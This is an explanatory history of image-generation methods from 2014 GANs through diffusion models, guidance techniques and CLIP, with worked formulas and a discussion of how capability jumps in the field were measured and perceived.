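# Progress in image generation from 2014 to diffusion models: how capability jumps were perceived and measured

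## From recognising pictures to making them

An image generator is a computer program that produces new pictures after learning from many existing ones. In 2014 such programs could produce handwritten digits, small grey faces and murky colour thumbnails. By 2022 anyone could type a sentence and get a detailed scene. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), users of the company's tools were making 4 billion images a week by November 2026. In the technical history *Image Generation Models*, Shirvani (2026) says the field moved out of its research niche in 2014 because of better algorithms, larger collections of data and more computing power.

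Generated pictures visibly improved, but it is much less clear how fast they improved, whether progress was steady or came in steps, and whether anyone could have predicted it. The answers depend on how one measures the pictures, and image generation is harder to measure than the older task of image recognition.

### Neural networks and the ImageNet contest

The programs in this history are neural networks. A neural network takes in numbers (for a picture, the brightness and colour of each dot), multiplies and adds them layer by layer, and outputs other numbers. The multipliers are called parameters, or weights, and they start out random. Training means running examples, called training data, through the network, measuring how far each output is from the desired one, and repeatedly adjusting the parameters slightly to reduce the difference. Anything the trained network can do with pictures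 of dogs depends on the values of its parameters, not on rules someone wrote about what dogs look like. In *From paintbrush to pixel*, Maerten and Soydaner (2024) describe the convolutional network, the kind researchers have used most for pictures, in which early layers detect simple visual features and later layers detect combinations of them.

Neural networks became well known for image classification, the task of naming what a photograph shows. The standard test was a yearly contest built on ImageNet, a collection that by August 2014 held 14.2 million photographs, sorted by hand into nearly 22,000 categories. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the rules. Every team could train on the same 1.2 million photographs from 1,000 categories. The organisers then gave teams new photographs without the labels. A program could make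 five guesses for each photograph, and it made an error only if none matched the single correct label.

The winning program got 28.2 per cent of the photographs wrong in 2010 and 25.8 per cent in 2011. In 2012 a team from the University of Toronto cut the error to 16.4 per cent with a large convolutional network of 60 million parameters, now usually called AlexNet. The runner-up that year, which used older methods, got 26.2 per cent wrong, slightly worse than the 2011 winner. In 2013 the contest attracted 24 teams, more than in the three previous years combined, and most of them used deep convolutional networks. The winning error fell to 11.7 per cent that year and 6.7 per cent in 2014.

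Russakovsky and colleagues also gave the task to two people. One practised on 500 photographs, labelled 1,500 more and got 5.1 per cent wrong, against 6.8 per cent for the 2014 winner on the same photographs. The other practised on only 100 and got 12.0 per cent wrong, nearly half of them because the right category had not come to mind. According to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the 2015 winner got 3.57 per cent wrong, beating the human figure of about 5 per cent, and the organisers retired the classification contest after a winning score of 2.25 per cent in 2017. The famous human benchmark was the score of one well-practised person. Even so, the contest gave the field a rare thing, a single number that everyone accepted and that fell year after year, and it made vision the showcase of deep learning (work with many-layered networks).

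### Why a drawing is harder to mark than a label

Take a photograph of a dog and ask a network to label it. (The real contest was fussier and often wanted the breed.) The right answer is "dog", somebody has written it down in advance, and a program can do the marking. During training the usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label:

penalty = −ln *p*(correct label)

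For a picture of a dog, a network that gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 incurs a penalty of about 0.11, while one that gives it 0.1 incurs a penalty of about 2.30. Training reduces this penalty, but the contest organisers count the errors.

When a researcher asks a network to draw a new dog, there are plenty of examples of acceptable pictures but no single correct image to compare the result with. A sleeping terrier would be acceptable, and so would a wet spaniel seen from behind, but nearly every other arrangement of pixels would not.

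The drawing can still be marked by comparing it, dot by dot, with a real photograph, but this rewards blur. Suppose a dot is black (0) in half of the suitable photographs and white (1) in the other half. A network that outputs black is right half the time and wrong by 1 the other half, so its average squared error is 0.5. A network that outputs mid-grey (0.5) is always wrong by 0.5, so its average squared error is only 0.25. Grey scores better, though none of the photographs has a grey dot there. When every dot is marked this way, the best-scoring dog is a smear, the average of many dogs. Shirvani traces the blurry output of variational autoencoders, an early family of image generators, to a training rule of this sort.

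The opposite failure is copying. A program that stored its training photographs and returned one would produce a flawless picture of a dog but would have made nothing new.

The modern period of image generation began with *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014), which introduced the generative adversarial network (GAN), an image generator trained against a second network that tries to tell its pictures from real ones. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged at the start that deep learning's most striking successes had come from networks that attach labels, and that generators had had less impact. To show that the GAN was not simply copying, they printed the nearest training example beside some of the generated pictures. To score it, they generated many pictures, placed a small bell-shaped hump of probability around each, and calculated how much probability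 the combined distribution gave to real pictures not used in training. Higher scores were better. The GAN scored 225 on handwritten digits, compared with 214 for the best of three rivals. On faces it scored 2,057, about one standard error below the best rival's 2,110.

Goodfellow and colleagues did not put much weight on these numbers. They warned that the method behind them was erratic and worked poorly for data with as many dimensions as pictures have, but called it the best available and asked for research into better ones. They claimed only that their pictures were at least competitive with those of the better existing generators. They could not say with any assurance that their pictures were better than anyone else's, whereas ImageNet entrants in the same year could separate first place from second with 99.9 per cent confidence.

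All later measures of image generators are also indirect, because there is no correct answer to check an image against. Some, such as the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID, 2017), compare a set of generated images with a set of real ones, and others rely on human judges.

### Realism, variety and prompt-following

Shirvani describes the aim of the field as producing new images that look both realistic and diverse. These are separate qualities, and once generators began to take written requests, or prompts, prompt-following became a third. Here, realism is how well a generated image could pass for a photograph or a human work. Variety is how much of the range of real images a generator covers. Prompt-following is how fully an image contains what the user requested, arranged as requested.

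An invented example shows how realism can improve while prompt-following and variety get worse. Someone asks two versions of a generator for ten pictures each of "a black dog on a red sofa". The old version draws ten different dogs. Seven are black and on a red sofa, but the fur is smudged and only two of the ten pictures could pass for photographs. All ten of the new version's pictures could pass for photographs, but every one shows the same golden retriever on a lawn. Whether the new version is an improvement depends on which quality matters. A person shown just one picture from each version would probably prefer the new version's.

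Real systems fail in these ways too, if less neatly. Goodfellow and colleagues warned that a GAN's generator, trained too long without updates to its opponent, may turn many different random inputs into the same picture. They called this "the Helvetica scenario". No single picture can reveal it, because each one may look fine. The software developer Simon Willison tested prompt-following in *Where's the raccoon with the ham radio?* (2026) by asking OpenAI's older model gpt-image-1 for a crowded puzzle picture with a raccoon holding a ham radio somewhere in it. The model produced a busy scene, but Willison could not find a raccoon. He also noticed that the result is hard to judge, because a picture designed to hide its subject looks much the same whether the raccoon is missing or well hidden.

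Progress in image classification was easier to measure because a label was either right or wrong, so higher accuracy meant a better classifier. Anyone claiming progress in image generation also has to specify what improved.

### What counts as a jump

A capability jump here means a gain on a named measure that is large compared with the earlier rate of gain on that measure. The AlexNet result of 2012 is the standard example, but even there the size of the jump depends on how it is calculated. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, published in February 2020 as part of an investigation into abrupt technological progress, calculated the jump on three scales.

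The winning error fell by 2.4 percentage points from 2010 to 2011 and by 9.4 points from 2011 to 2012. At the earlier rate, a fall of 9.4 points would have taken nearly four years, so the 2012 winner, AlexNet, came about three years early. But a fall from 50 to 49 per cent is surely easier than a fall from 2 to 1, so AI Impacts thought it more plausible to use a scale on which points count for more as the error shrinks. AlexNet came four years early on the logarithm of the error, where every halving counts the same, and six years early on one divided by the error, so the choice of scale alone can double the estimate. All three figures fall short of the ten-year mark that AI Impacts used to pick out the largest breaks. They also rest on a single year of earlier change, because there had been only two previous contests.

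A measure can improve sharply without viewers noticing much difference. Between 2014 and 2015 the winning ImageNet error rate nearly halved, from 6.7 to 3.57 per cent, which is a large gain on a logarithmic scale. A person looking through a hundred labelled photographs would have seen about three fewer mistakes.

Viewers may also perceive a leap that nobody has measured. When OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, compared the step from gpt-image-1 to the new gpt-image-2 with the step from GPT-3 to GPT-5, language models that the company had released five years apart. Willison, who reported the remark, gives no measure for it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils Image Model That's Better at Charts and Diagrams* (2026) lists improvements that the company announced, including more detail, closer attention to instructions and text in several languages. These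 qualities might have advanced at different rates. The size of the leap also depends on the starting point. The AI Track's *OpenAI Releases ChatGPT Images 2.0 With Visual Reasoning* mentions an intermediate model, GPT-Image-1.5, from December 2025. Altman's comparison skipped that model and so combined the gains of at least two releases. He may well have been right about how the new pictures looked, but his remark is evidence of an impression, and he had an interest in the product.

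Public access to image generators doesn't track their quality. A laboratory can keep a strong generator private for months, and a product can spread widely without making better pictures than its rivals. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) announced that the company's September 2026 model was open to ChatGPT users on every tier from the first day. People were then making more than 3 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, and eight weeks later the figure was 4 billion. This fast growth in use doesn't show whether the images became more realistic or varied. In the same month, the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen Image 2.1, a generator with downloadable parameters. Martindale (2026), in *Alibaba claims new Qwen Image 2.1 AI model beats Google Nano Banana*, reported that it has only 7 billion parameters and can make a picture in under 30 seconds on the kind of graphics card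 found in home computers. Even if its pictures had been no better than those of the big companies' models, it would still have changed what people could do at home without paying for each image.

The table gives the order in which the main systems appeared, along with a few recent ones for comparison.

| Date | System | What it offered |
|---|---|---|
| June 2014 | Generative adversarial network (GAN) | Small pictures of digits, faces and objects |
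| 2015 | DCGAN | A GAN built from convolutional networks |
| 2019 | StyleGAN | Faces with adjustable features, such as age or glasses |
| January 2021 | DALL·E (OpenAI) | Pictures from a written prompt |
| April 2022 | DALL·E 2 (OpenAI) | Sharper, more detailed pictures from a prompt |
| 2022 | Midjourney | A prompt-based tool, used for a prize-winning picture at the Colorado State Fair |
| August 2022 | Stable Diffusion | A prompt-based generator with downloadable parameters |
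| 2023 | DALL·E 3 (OpenAI) | The successor to DALL·E 2 |
| December 2025 | GPT-Image-1.5 (OpenAI) | An update to ChatGPT's image generator |
| April 2026 | ChatGPT Images 2.0 (OpenAI) | Charts, diagrams and text in several languages |
| September 2026 | ChatGPT Images 2.5 (OpenAI) | More precise editing and closer likeness to reference photographs |
| September 2026 | Qwen Image 2.1 (Alibaba) | A small generator that runs on a home graphics card |
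| November 2026 | Images 2.6 (OpenAI) | Faster generation and short animations |

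## How generative adversarial networks made images, 2014 to 2019

Scoring images pixel by pixel had led to blurry results. Goodfellow and colleagues avoided this by using a second network to score the images. It learned from examples what real images look like, so it could reject blurry ones. Researchers spent the next five years getting the method to work on larger and more varied images.

### How the two networks train each other

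The generator, *G*, turns a list of random numbers, *z*, into a picture. Different numbers should give different pictures. The discriminator, *D*, estimates the probability that a picture came from the training data rather than the generator. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the pair to counterfeiters and police, who each improve because the other does.

Both networks start with random parameters, so the first generated pictures are noise. Training then repeats this cycle many thousands of times:

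1. Run a batch of random inputs through the generator, and pick an equal number of real pictures.
2. Adjust the discriminator's parameters slightly, so that its output rises for the real pictures and falls for the generated ones.
3. Run a fresh batch of random inputs through the generator and then the discriminator. Adjust only the generator's parameters, so that the discriminator's output for these pictures rises.

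In the last step, the training program uses calculus to work out how a small change in each pixel would alter the discriminator's output, and then how a small change in each of the generator's parameters would alter those pixels. These calculations determine the corrections to the generator, which never receives a photograph, so training cannot copy pieces of photographs directly into its parameters. Researchers usually discard the discriminator after training.

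### The objective and its ideal end point

The two networks pull a single quantity in opposite directions:

min over *G*, max over *D*, of *V* = E[ln *D*(*x*)] + E[ln(1 − *D*(*G*(*z*)))]

Here *x* is a real picture and E means the average over many pictures. Updates to the discriminator push *V* up, and updates to the generator push it down. A discriminator that scores every real picture 0.9 and every generated one 0.1 has a *V* of 2 ln 0.9, or about −0.21. One that scores every picture 0.5 has a *V* of 2 ln 0.5, or about −1.39.

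For any fixed generator, it is possible to work out the best discriminator one picture at a time. Write *p*_data for how common a picture is among real pictures and *p*_g for how common it is among generated ones. The picture contributes *p*_data ln *D* + *p*_g ln(1 − *D*) to *V*, and this is largest where its slope is zero, which gives

*D*(*x*) = *p*_data(*x*) / (*p*_data(*x*) + *p*_g(*x*))

The best possible discriminator gives a score of 0.75 to a picture that is three times as common among real pictures as among generated ones. If the generator reproduces the real distribution exactly, every picture scores ½ and the discriminator can only guess. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that this is the generator's only optimum. Against the best discriminator, *V* then equals −ln 4 (about −1.39), and any mismatch between the two distributions makes it higher.

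The proof applies to probability distributions rather than networks with a limited number of parameters, and it assumes that the discriminator reaches its optimum after every change to the generator. In practice, Goodfellow and colleagues made one discriminator update per generator update because that took the least computation. An output of ½ also does not show that the pictures are good, since a discriminator that has learned nothing may output ½ too.

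"Generative Adversarial Nets" also departs from its own formula in practice. Early in training, the generated pictures are so bad that the discriminator's output, *D*, is close to 0 for all of them. There, ln(1 − *D*) barely changes with the discriminator's internal score, so the generator gets hardly any correction. The paper's solution was to train the generator to raise ln *D* instead, which has the same end point but gives a push 99 times as strong when *D* is 0.01.

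### Unstable training and mode collapse

Even with this change, training works only while the two networks stay roughly matched. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), if the discriminator gets too far ahead, the generator stops learning because it receives no useful corrections, and if the generator gets ahead, it may settle on a few kinds of picture that get past the discriminator. This second failure, the Helvetica scenario, is better known as mode collapse, where a mode is a cluster of similar examples in the data. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) describes complete collapse as rare but partial collapse as common, with many of the pictures sharing a colour or texture, or showing the same dog from different angles.

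Suppose half of the real examples in a toy dataset are points near A, the other half are points near B, and the generator produces only points near B. By the formula above, the best discriminator gives A a value of 0.5/(0.5 + 0) = 1 and B a value of 0.5/(0.5 + 1) = ⅓. *V* is then about −0.95, which is worse for the generator than the −1.39 it would get by covering both clusters. But training moves the generator in small steps, and because there are no real points between A and B, a generated point that moves a little way from B will probably get a lower value. If the generator does reach A, it may move all its points there at once, because A has the higher value for every random input. The discriminator's next updates then lower A's value and raise B's, and the cycle repeats.

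The tutorial traces the problem to the order in which the two networks are optimised. A generator trained against the best possible discriminator has to cover both clusters, but one trained against a fixed discriminator does best by putting everything on the single point with the highest value. Alternating updates don't clearly favour either order. Training the discriminator to its best at every step would help, but a discriminator that good gives the generator no useful corrections. *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) points out that the remedies for the two problems conflict.

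### From bedrooms to a thousand classes

Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, found design rules through extensive experimentation that kept training stable on a range of datasets. Their system, DCGAN, used convolutional layers nearly throughout. Its generator arranged 100 random numbers into a small grid of coarse features, which four layers enlarged to a picture of 64 by 64 pixels. Batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a layer so that they average zero and have a standard spread over a batch of pictures, was critical. It kept deep generators from collapsing every output to a single point, but using it in every layer made training oscillate, so Radford and colleagues left it out of the generator's last layer and the discriminator's first.

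DCGAN produced recognisable bedrooms and faces, and some changes to its random inputs had predictable effects on the images. Radford and colleagues averaged the inputs for faces looking left, did the same for faces looking right, and found that adding the difference between the two averages to the inputs for new faces turned the heads. Training was still not fully stable, and parts of the network sometimes collapsed when training went on for longer.

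Larger pictures made the balance harder to keep, because fine detail gives the discriminator more ways to tell real from generated. They also take up more memory, so each batch has to be smaller. *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* (Karras, Aila and colleagues, 2017) started with pictures of only 4 by 4 pixels. Once the networks could handle these, the researchers added layers to both and doubled the width and height, fading the new layers in gradually so that they wouldn't disrupt the trained ones. They repeated this up to 1024 by 1024, 256 times as many pixels as in DCGAN's pictures. The networks thus learned overall structure before detail, and most of the training used small pictures, which need less computation. Training up to full size on 6.4 million pictures took 96 hours, against an estimated 520 hours without the growing.

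Karras and colleagues also gave the discriminator a number measuring how much the pictures in each batch differed. A low number helped it recognize a batch of near-identical faces as generated, which pushed the generator to vary them. They thought the results were still a long way from true photorealism, and noted that the networks had trouble with constraints such as keeping straight objects straight. But they thought convincing faces might be within reach.

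A year later, Karras, Laine and Aila (2018) introduced StyleGAN in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*. They redesigned the generator and kept the discriminator's design unchanged. Earlier generators received random numbers at the first layer. StyleGAN starts every image from the same learned grid and passes the random numbers through a separate eight-layer network, whose output sets the strength of the features at every later layer. Extra random noise, added pixel by pixel, controls details such as the placement of individual hairs.

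This let StyleGAN mix faces. Copying the settings for the coarsest layers from one face to another transferred pose, face shape and glasses. The middle layers controlled smaller facial features and whether the eyes were open, and the finest layers mainly controlled the colour scheme. Part of StyleGAN's advance was therefore greater control over the image, which a row of its best faces doesn't show.

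These face generators had to learn only one kind of subject. *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, 2018) introduced BigGAN, a single generator for all 1,000 ImageNet classes that received the desired class as an extra input. BigGAN more than tripled the previous best Inception Score, an automatic score that is higher when pictures are varied and confidently recognisable. Much of the gain came from using two to four times as many parameters as earlier systems and batches of 2,048 pictures, eight times the previous number. Brock and colleagues suspected that larger batches helped because each covered more modes.

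They also found a way to trade variety for realism after training, which they called the truncation trick. The random inputs normally come from a bell curve. Redrawing any number that lies too far from zero makes individual pictures look better but also more alike, and with a very tight limit each class shrinks towards a single typical picture. Users can therefore make the same trained network's pictures look more or less realistic by changing the limit.

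Larger scale did not eliminate the instability. When BigGAN was trained on ImageNet, image quality eventually collapsed from its best to its worst within a few hundred updates, so Brock and colleagues used copies of the model saved before that point. They could prevent the collapse by constraining the discriminator, but this greatly reduced quality. The discriminator had also memorised its training photographs, classifying them with over 98 per cent accuracy but doing no better than chance on photographs held back from training. The generator apparently had not memorised them, since its images differed visibly from the nearest training photographs. On a much larger set of 292 million photographs, training stayed stable for hundreds of thousands of updates, which left open how much further GANs could have scaled.

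| System | Largest pictures, in pixels | Main training data | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN (2015) | 64 × 64 | About 3 million bedrooms; 350,000 faces | A Titan X graphics card |
| Progressive growing (2017) | 1024 × 1024 | 30,000 faces | 8 Tesla V100 graphics cards for 4 days |
| StyleGAN (2018) | 1024 × 1024 | 70,000 faces | 8 Tesla V100 graphics cards for about a week |
| BigGAN (2018) | 512 × 512 | ImageNet's 1,000 classes | 128 to 512 cores of Google's TPU chips, mostly for 24 to 48 hours |

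### Why faces came first

The training data made generating faces much easier. For the 2017 system, Karras and colleagues began with 202,599 photographs of celebrities. A program used the marked positions of the eyes and mouth to rotate and crop each picture, and they kept the 30,000 with the best image quality. Because the eyes are always in much the same place in these pictures, a network can learn what belongs in each part of the image without also learning to handle differences in the face's position and angle. A similar automatic process aligned the 70,000 faces used to train StyleGAN.

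StyleGAN generated cats less well than faces. Karras and colleagues trained it on cats for nearly three times as long, measured by the number of images shown during training, and at a sixteenth of the pixels per image. They still found cats difficult and attributed this to the variation in pose, zoom and background. Lack of alignment can't be the whole explanation, though, because bedrooms came out so well that the most objectionable flaws were often compression artifacts inherited from the training photographs.

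ImageNet is difficult because it has only about 1,200 training photographs per class, the subject may be anywhere and at any size, and one network has to learn a thousand classes. When the 2017 system went beyond faces, it avoided this last problem by using a separate network for each of 30 categories. BigGAN did well on dogs, which are common in ImageNet and which Brock and colleagues thought depended mostly on texture. It did much worse on crowds and unaligned human faces, which depend on large-scale structure. Viewers also quickly notice errors in images of people.

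In the same year that StyleGAN generated detailed portraits of more than a million pixels, the leading general-purpose GAN did poorly at generating people in ordinary photographs. A strip of steadily improving faces, such as the one Goodfellow made famous, shows progress on the subject where GANs had the most help.

### Drawing from captions

Several groups were already trying to generate images from whole sentences rather than class labels such as "dog". According to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), GAN-like systems led this work for a long time. Mansimov, Parisotto and colleagues (2015) made an important early attempt in *Generating Images from Captions with Attention*, combining a variational autoencoder with a GAN. The autoencoder added patches to a canvas step by step, giving more weight to some words of the caption than to others, and the GAN sharpened the blurry results. They trained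 the system on COCO, a collection of 82,783 everyday scenes with at least five captions each, with the images reduced to 32 by 32 pixels.

Mansimov and colleagues tested their system by changing words in the captions. All the school buses in the training data were yellow, but captions specifying a red, green or blue one produced something like a school bus in the right colour. A caption describing a stop sign flying in blue skies also produced a reasonable picture, though the data contained no such scene. Swapping "cat" for "dog" changed little, because the system produced a vaguely animal shape either way. Replacing "beach" with "sun" in another caption made no visible difference, and the weights showed that the system had not used the word.

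Reed, Akata and colleagues (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Text to Image Synthesis*, used a GAN throughout and doubled the image width and height to 64 pixels. An ordinary discriminator can reject an image that looks fake, but it isn't directly trained to check whether a realistic image matches its caption. Reed and colleagues therefore added real photographs with the wrong captions and trained the discriminator to reject those as well. They also trained the generator on blends of two captions, which gave it many more training examples without requiring new text.

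Reed and colleagues' system drew plausible birds and flowers, including species it had not trained on. The datasets were small and narrow, with 11,788 images of birds and 8,189 of flowers. On COCO's mixed scenes, the pictures looked encouraging from a distance but were seldom coherent close up, and baseball players were blobs without distinct limbs. Reed and colleagues found their pictures sharper than those of Mansimov and colleagues, an improvement in realism. Prompt-following had not improved, at least on one test, in which the older system responded more noticeably when a single word changed.

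*StackGAN* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2016) split the work between two GANs. The first sketched rough shapes and colours from the caption, and the second used the sketch and the caption to produce a detailed image of 256 by 256 pixels. Systems that generated images from captions also lacked variety, which Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* attributed to mode collapse, though StackGAN's images seemed more varied than those of earlier GANs.

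In these GANs, a single summary of the sentence guided the whole picture. *AttnGAN* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) let different regions depend on different words, so a bird's head could be generated mostly from the words describing it. A separately trained network compared regions with words and penalised poor matches. AttnGAN beat the previous best Inception Score by 14 per cent on birds and by 170 per cent on COCO. That score does not depend on the caption, so these gains are not evidence that the pictures matched their captions.

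## How diffusion models and text prompts took over, 2020 to 2022

Most of the systems that made image generation famous in 2022 used a network trained to remove noise from pictures, rather than the two competing networks of a GAN. Their users could describe what they wanted in ordinary sentences.

### Destroying a picture and learning to restore it

A diffusion model is an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step. The method is almost as old as the GAN. Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics*, took it from statistical physics, which studies processes such as ink spreading through water. They added random noise to the data in small steps until nothing of the original remained, then trained a model to reverse the process. Reversing it all at once would be very hard. But if each step adds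 only a little noise from a bell curve, the reverse step is also very close to a bell curve, and the model only has to estimate the curve's centre and spread. The 2015 experiments covered handwritten digits, tiny colour photographs, and pictures of bark and dead leaves.

Five years later, Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, still knew of no demonstration that diffusion models could make high-quality pictures, and set out to provide one. They used 1,000 steps and fixed the noise schedule in advance. The variance of the noise added at step *t*, written β_t, rises evenly from 0.0001 at the first step to 0.02 at the last. Each step also shrinks the picture slightly, so that the values don't grow as noise piles up. Multiplying together (1 − β) for every step up to *t* gives ᾱ_t, the share of the signal that is left. A single formula then produces the noisy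 picture for any step directly:

*x*_t = √ᾱ_t · *x*_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

Here *x*_0 is the real picture and ε is a set of random numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution. On this schedule, the signal's share falls to one half at about step 260. By step 1,000 it is about 0.00004, and the picture is effectively noise.

Training repeats a short cycle:

1. Pick a real picture, a random step number and a fresh sheet of noise.
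2. Mix the picture and the noise with the formula above.
3. Run the mixture and the step number through the network, which outputs a prediction of the noise.
4. Adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the squared error of the prediction.

The penalty is therefore

*L* = E[‖ε − ε_θ(*x*_t, *t*)‖²]

where ε_θ is the network's prediction and the double bars stand for adding up the squared differences over the whole picture.

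At the point of half signal and half noise, ᾱ is 0.5 and both square roots are about 0.707. Ho and colleagues rescaled brightness from the usual 0 to 255 to a range of −1 to 1, so a fairly bright pixel of 204 becomes 0.6. If the random number for this pixel is −0.4, its noisy value is 0.707 × 0.6 − 0.707 × 0.4, or about 0.14. The network receives the whole noisy picture, including this value, and has to output the noise. If it outputs −0.3 for this pixel, the error is 0.1 and the penalty is 0.01. Rearranging the formula also gives an estimate of the original pixel, (0.14 + 0.707 × 0.3) / 0.707, or about 0.5, which is a little darker than the true 0.6.

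To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise at step 1,000 and works down to step 1. At each step, it uses the network to predict the noise, subtracts a small part of that prediction, rescales the result and, except at the last step, adds a little fresh noise.

A diffusion network is trained with a squared-error penalty, which also favours a blurry picture when a network has to draw a whole dog in one step. So when the diffusion network's input is nearly pure noise, its best prediction corresponds to a blurry average of the training pictures. But the program moves only a small way towards that average before running the network again. Chance patterns in the noise push the early steps towards one layout, and later predictions have to fit that layout. By the end, so few pictures would fit that their average is sharp.

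Much of the improvement in 2020 came from simplifying the penalty used in training. The theory behind diffusion models gives each noise level its own weight in that penalty. Ho and colleagues dropped the weights, which shifted training away from nearly clean pictures and towards noisier, harder ones. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs, this cut the FID from 13.5 to 3.2. Their larger pictures of bedrooms and churches were about as good as those from the progressively grown GAN of 2017. The basic idea had been in print for five years, though the result may have looked sudden to anyone who had not been following diffusion models.

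### Steadier training, slower drawing

A GAN's generator learns from a discriminator that is also being trained, so the standard for a good picture changes during training. In diffusion training, the objective is fixed because the program adds the noise that the network learns to predict, and therefore has the exact answer to compare with each prediction. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, list this fixed objective among the method's advantages, along with easy scaling and better coverage of the data.

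In the toy dataset with half of its points near A and half near B, a GAN's generator can stop producing points near A for a while. A diffusion network has to cover both groups, because ignoring A would cause large errors on half of its training examples, and those errors don't depend on an opposing network that might later change. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) wrote in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* that diffusion models do not suffer from mode collapse or the instabilities of GANs. That is a little too strong as a general rule, since Ho and colleagues had found some versions of their own set-up unstable, including one that used the same unweighted penalty but predicted a slightly cleaner picture instead of the noise.

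The drawback of diffusion models is that they are slow. A GAN generates an image in one pass through its generator, while the 2020 diffusion model needed 1,000 passes in sequence. Rombach and colleagues estimated that a leading diffusion model takes about five days to generate 50,000 images on an A100, a data-centre graphics card, or nearly nine seconds per image.

Researchers soon cut the number of passes. *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (Song, Meng and Ermon, 2020) kept the training procedure and changed only how the trained model generated images, which made generation 10 to 50 times faster. *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Nichol and Dhariwal, 2021) reported that a model that also learned how much randomness to use at each step needed about a tenth as many passes, with negligible loss of quality. Diffusion models still needed many more passes than GANs, which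 generate an image in one.

### Guidance with a classifier and without one

BigGAN's users could trade variety for realism by restricting the random inputs. The obvious equivalent for a diffusion model, adding less noise while generating an image, only makes the image blurry. Dhariwal and Nichol suspected that diffusion models still trailed GANs on ImageNet partly because they lacked such a control, and developed one.

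Their method, classifier guidance, needs a second network that identifies the class of a noisy picture. At each step of generation, the program calculates how to change the pixels to raise the classifier's probability for the desired class, and adjusts the picture in that direction. A scale factor sets the size of the adjustment. With a model trained on ImageNet without labels and a scale of 1, the classifier gave the desired class a probability of about 50 per cent, but the pictures did not look like that class. Larger scales raised the probability to nearly 100 per cent, and at a scale of 10 a request for corgis produced recognisable corgis.

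Guidance also helped models trained with labels. Dhariwal and Nichol measured realism by precision, the share of generated pictures that fall within the range of the real ones. They measured variety by recall, the share of real pictures that fall within the range of the generated ones. The table gives their results for ImageNet pictures of 256 by 256 pixels and includes BigGAN-deep, a later version of BigGAN, for comparison.

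| Model | Precision (realism) | Recall (variety) |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, no guidance | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Diffusion, guidance scale 1 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Diffusion, guidance scale 10 | 0.88 | 0.32 |
| BigGAN-deep | 0.87 | 0.28 |

With strong guidance, the diffusion model was close to the GAN, BigGAN-deep, in both visual quality and variety. With moderate guidance, it produced more varied pictures than the GAN at similar visual quality. For example, BigGAN-deep's pictures of tench, a fish that anglers like to pose with, showed people holding the fish, while the diffusion model also produced pictures of the fish alone.

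Researchers had to train the classifier on noisy images, so they could not use an existing one. The Inception Score and FID also rely on a classifier network, so a method that adjusts pixels to suit one classifier might raise its scores partly by fooling another. To test this, Ho and Salimans removed the classifier in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022), first presented at a workshop in 2021.

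They trained one network to work both with and without a label by hiding the label from a random share of the training examples (10 or 20 per cent worked equally well). During drawing, the program runs the network twice at each step, once with the label *c* and once without it, and combines the two noise predictions:

ε̃ = (1 + *w*) · ε_θ(*x*_t, *c*) − *w* · ε_θ(*x*_t)

Here *w* is the guidance strength. The formula returns the ordinary prediction with the label when *w* is zero, and increasingly exaggerates the difference the label makes as *w* rises.

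Suppose that, for the earlier noisy pixel of 0.14, the network predicts noise of 0.5 without a label and 0.3 with the label "malamute". With *w* at 3, the guided prediction is 4 × 0.3 − 3 × 0.5 = −0.3. The implied original pixel is −0.3 without the label, −0.1 with it and 0.5 with guidance, so guidance brightens the pixel four times as much as the label alone. Ho and Salimans noticed that strongly guided pictures had saturated colours, as one might expect when so many pixels change this much.

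Ho and Salimans measured the trade-off between image quality and variety on ImageNet pictures of 128 by 128 pixels. The Inception Score rose from 82 without guidance to 421 at a guidance strength of 4. FID, which is more sensitive to missing variety, was best at a strength of 0.3 and then steadily worsened. So a model can raise classifier-based scores without following a classifier's corrections. This answers the narrower worry about fooling the scores, but not whether they match what people see. Ho and Salimans were also uneasy about the loss of variety, which could matter most for subjects already rare in the training data.

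Running the network twice per step slows image generation. When Ho and Salimans halved the number of steps to compensate, their model scored slightly worse on FID than the classifier-guided one. Their simpler method still became more widely used. One reason it produces better images, according to the survey *Generative Models* (2026), is that a classifier can get the label right from a small part of an image, whereas the guided diffusion model has to account for the whole image.

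### CLIP and DALL·E

Unlike class labels, captions can vary almost without limit, but before 2021 most systems that generated images from captions were trained on about 100,000 images or fewer. Two OpenAI projects announced in January 2021 instead used hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet.

The first, CLIP, scores how well any caption fits any image, but does not generate images itself. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) described it in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* and trained it on 400 million image-caption pairs. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and another does the same for a caption. Each training step takes 32,768 pairs and compares every image with every caption, for more than a billion combinations. Training raises the cosine similarity of the true pairs, a measure that reaches 1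 when two lists point in the same direction, and lowers it for all the others. Radford and colleagues first tried training a network to predict the exact words of each caption, but found this far less efficient because the same picture can be described in many ways. Image generators used CLIP's score in several ways.

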